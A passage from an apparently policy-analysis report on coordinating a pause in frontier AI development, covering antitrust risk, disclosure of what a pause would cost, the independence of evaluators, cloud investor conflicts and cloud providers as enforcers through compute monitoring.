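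AI Futures Project acknowledges that labs could get around the rule. A lab might have another company generate training data as a "customer", or prepare the data before a pause began. The group would therefore forbid labs to buy AI-generated data or train on what customers write, and would have auditors check that they comply. It also considers a simpler rule under which labs could use only models at least nine months old for AI research, a much longer wait than Amodei's.

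### When rivals agree to slow down

If a law sets the waiting period, the labs don't have to agree on one among themselves. A private agreement could break the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. Holland & Knight explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors, including "naked" restrictions on output, as illegal whatever their purpose. Courts judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

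A promise by two labs to slow down together could fall into the first group, and a safety motive would then probably not make it legal. An agreement to do safety research together would be much easier to defend if each lab still chose its own timetable. A lab that pauses on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, is not making an agreement.

Lawyers disagree about how serious the antitrust risk is. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* quotes John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge, who thinks the labs have trapped themselves by talking about a slowdown instead of common safety procedures. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe help competition and that the law protects them. But Clubic also describes a European case in which carmakers that had worked together on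 cleaner exhausts were fined about $1 billion for agreeing not to do better than the law required.

Amodei has asked for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law that would let labs discuss certain safety measures. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

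Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption together, because both could protect them from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that he said any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting.

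Labs can use an existing procedure to ask the department whether it would challenge a particular plan. A favourable answer would reduce the risk but would not stop a private company from suing. The agencies' 2014 statement on sharing information about cyber threats is also of limited help, because it covers technical warnings but not agreements about the speed of development or release dates. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* found no replacement.

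An independent body could at least reduce the need for direct contact between labs. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) suggests that labs share safety information through a government or private intermediary. A cloud company would be a poor intermediary. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have financial ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a competition authority might suspect them of passing one lab's plans to the other.

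### Disclosure and outside evaluators

If a lab disclosed what a pause would cost, investors and regulators could more easily judge how free it is to pause. US securities rules, however, let companies redact some confidential contract terms.

The most useful figures to disclose would be how much a lab would still owe its suppliers, and how much funding it would lose, if it halted all large training runs for 90 days. A lab could publish both without revealing chip prices, but no known rule requires it to. Rivals might use the figures to work out how long the lab could afford to pause, so it might be safer to give them only to a regulator. Securities rules would not cover a private company such as OpenAI, but a law with thresholds like those Anthropic proposed could.

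Embedded evaluators could check whether a pause was real. Both labs have promised them access, and Amodei says they can examine a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", according to The Indian Express. Evaluators could also read supply contracts and ask managers whether a supplier had pressed them to continue training. This would go beyond the role Amodei has described, which concerns safety practices and training.

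The evaluators' independence is open to question. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The same article reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If an evaluator's report decided whether a lab could suspend billions of dollars in payments, suppliers would have good reason to object to an evaluator paid by the lab. The lab and its suppliers could choose and pay for the evaluator together.

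The White House accord of September also calls for an outside auditor, but AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* notes that the accord names no auditors, sets no deadlines and has no penalties.

### Separating investing from supplying

Competition authorities could try to separate a cloud supplier's investment in a lab from its sales to that lab. The strictest remedy would ban cloud companies from owning shares in labs they supply. As a precedent, in 1906 the US Congress banned railways from carrying most goods they had produced, because railways that owned coal mines could favour their own coal over their competitors'. A milder remedy would let cloud companies invest but forbid them to demand cloud spending in return. No authority is known to have ordered either remedy for an AI partnership.

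A forced separation would be expensive now. At the offering price, Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic were together worth about $305 billion, more than three times the size of the company's record listing. Selling them quickly would lower the share price for all shareholders.

Separating investment from cloud supply might not make a pause much easier. The lab would still owe its minimum payments, and a supplier without shares might be less patient during a long pause, because it would lose less if the lab went bankrupt. The clearest gain would be in future funding, because money from investors who sell the lab nothing is less likely to depend on the lab installing more of a supplier's machines. Ordinary lenders might impose other strict conditions, though.

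### Cloud providers as enforcers

Most of these measures treat suppliers as a possible obstacle to a pause, but *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, proposes that governments make use of them. Providers would protect the systems they host, keep records of large customers, check what those customers are doing, and act against those that break the rules, for instance by cutting off their access. Heim and colleagues argue that a provider can often tell training from inference, and estimate how much compute a job has used, without reading the customer's data. Belfield suggests similar rules, including reports on how data centres are used and official approval before large training runs.

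If this worked, each lab could be more confident that its rivals had paused. But a lab could split its work among several providers, so each would see only part of it. Reinforcement learning is also harder to recognise than pretraining, because the model generates many answers during training, much as it does when serving customers.

A provider that owns part of a lab would have reasons not to report the lab's violations. Amazon's minimum income from Anthropic averages $11 billion a year. If Amazon reported a violation and Anthropic's shares fell by 10 per cent from the offering price, Amazon's stake would lose nearly $16 billion in value. Google would have a similar reason not to report, but it could also gain if a rival to Gemini had to stop training. A provider could therefore enforce the rules too weakly or too eagerly.

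Banks have a comparable conflict when a profitable customer makes suspicious payments. Governments require them to report these payments and fine them heavily if they don't. Cloud companies could similarly be required to send usage records to an agency, which would decide whether to order a shutdown. An official order would also help protect a provider against claims that it broke its contract by cutting off the lab. If a lab runs its own data centres, as Anthropic plans to do, the agency would need to get the records directly from the lab.
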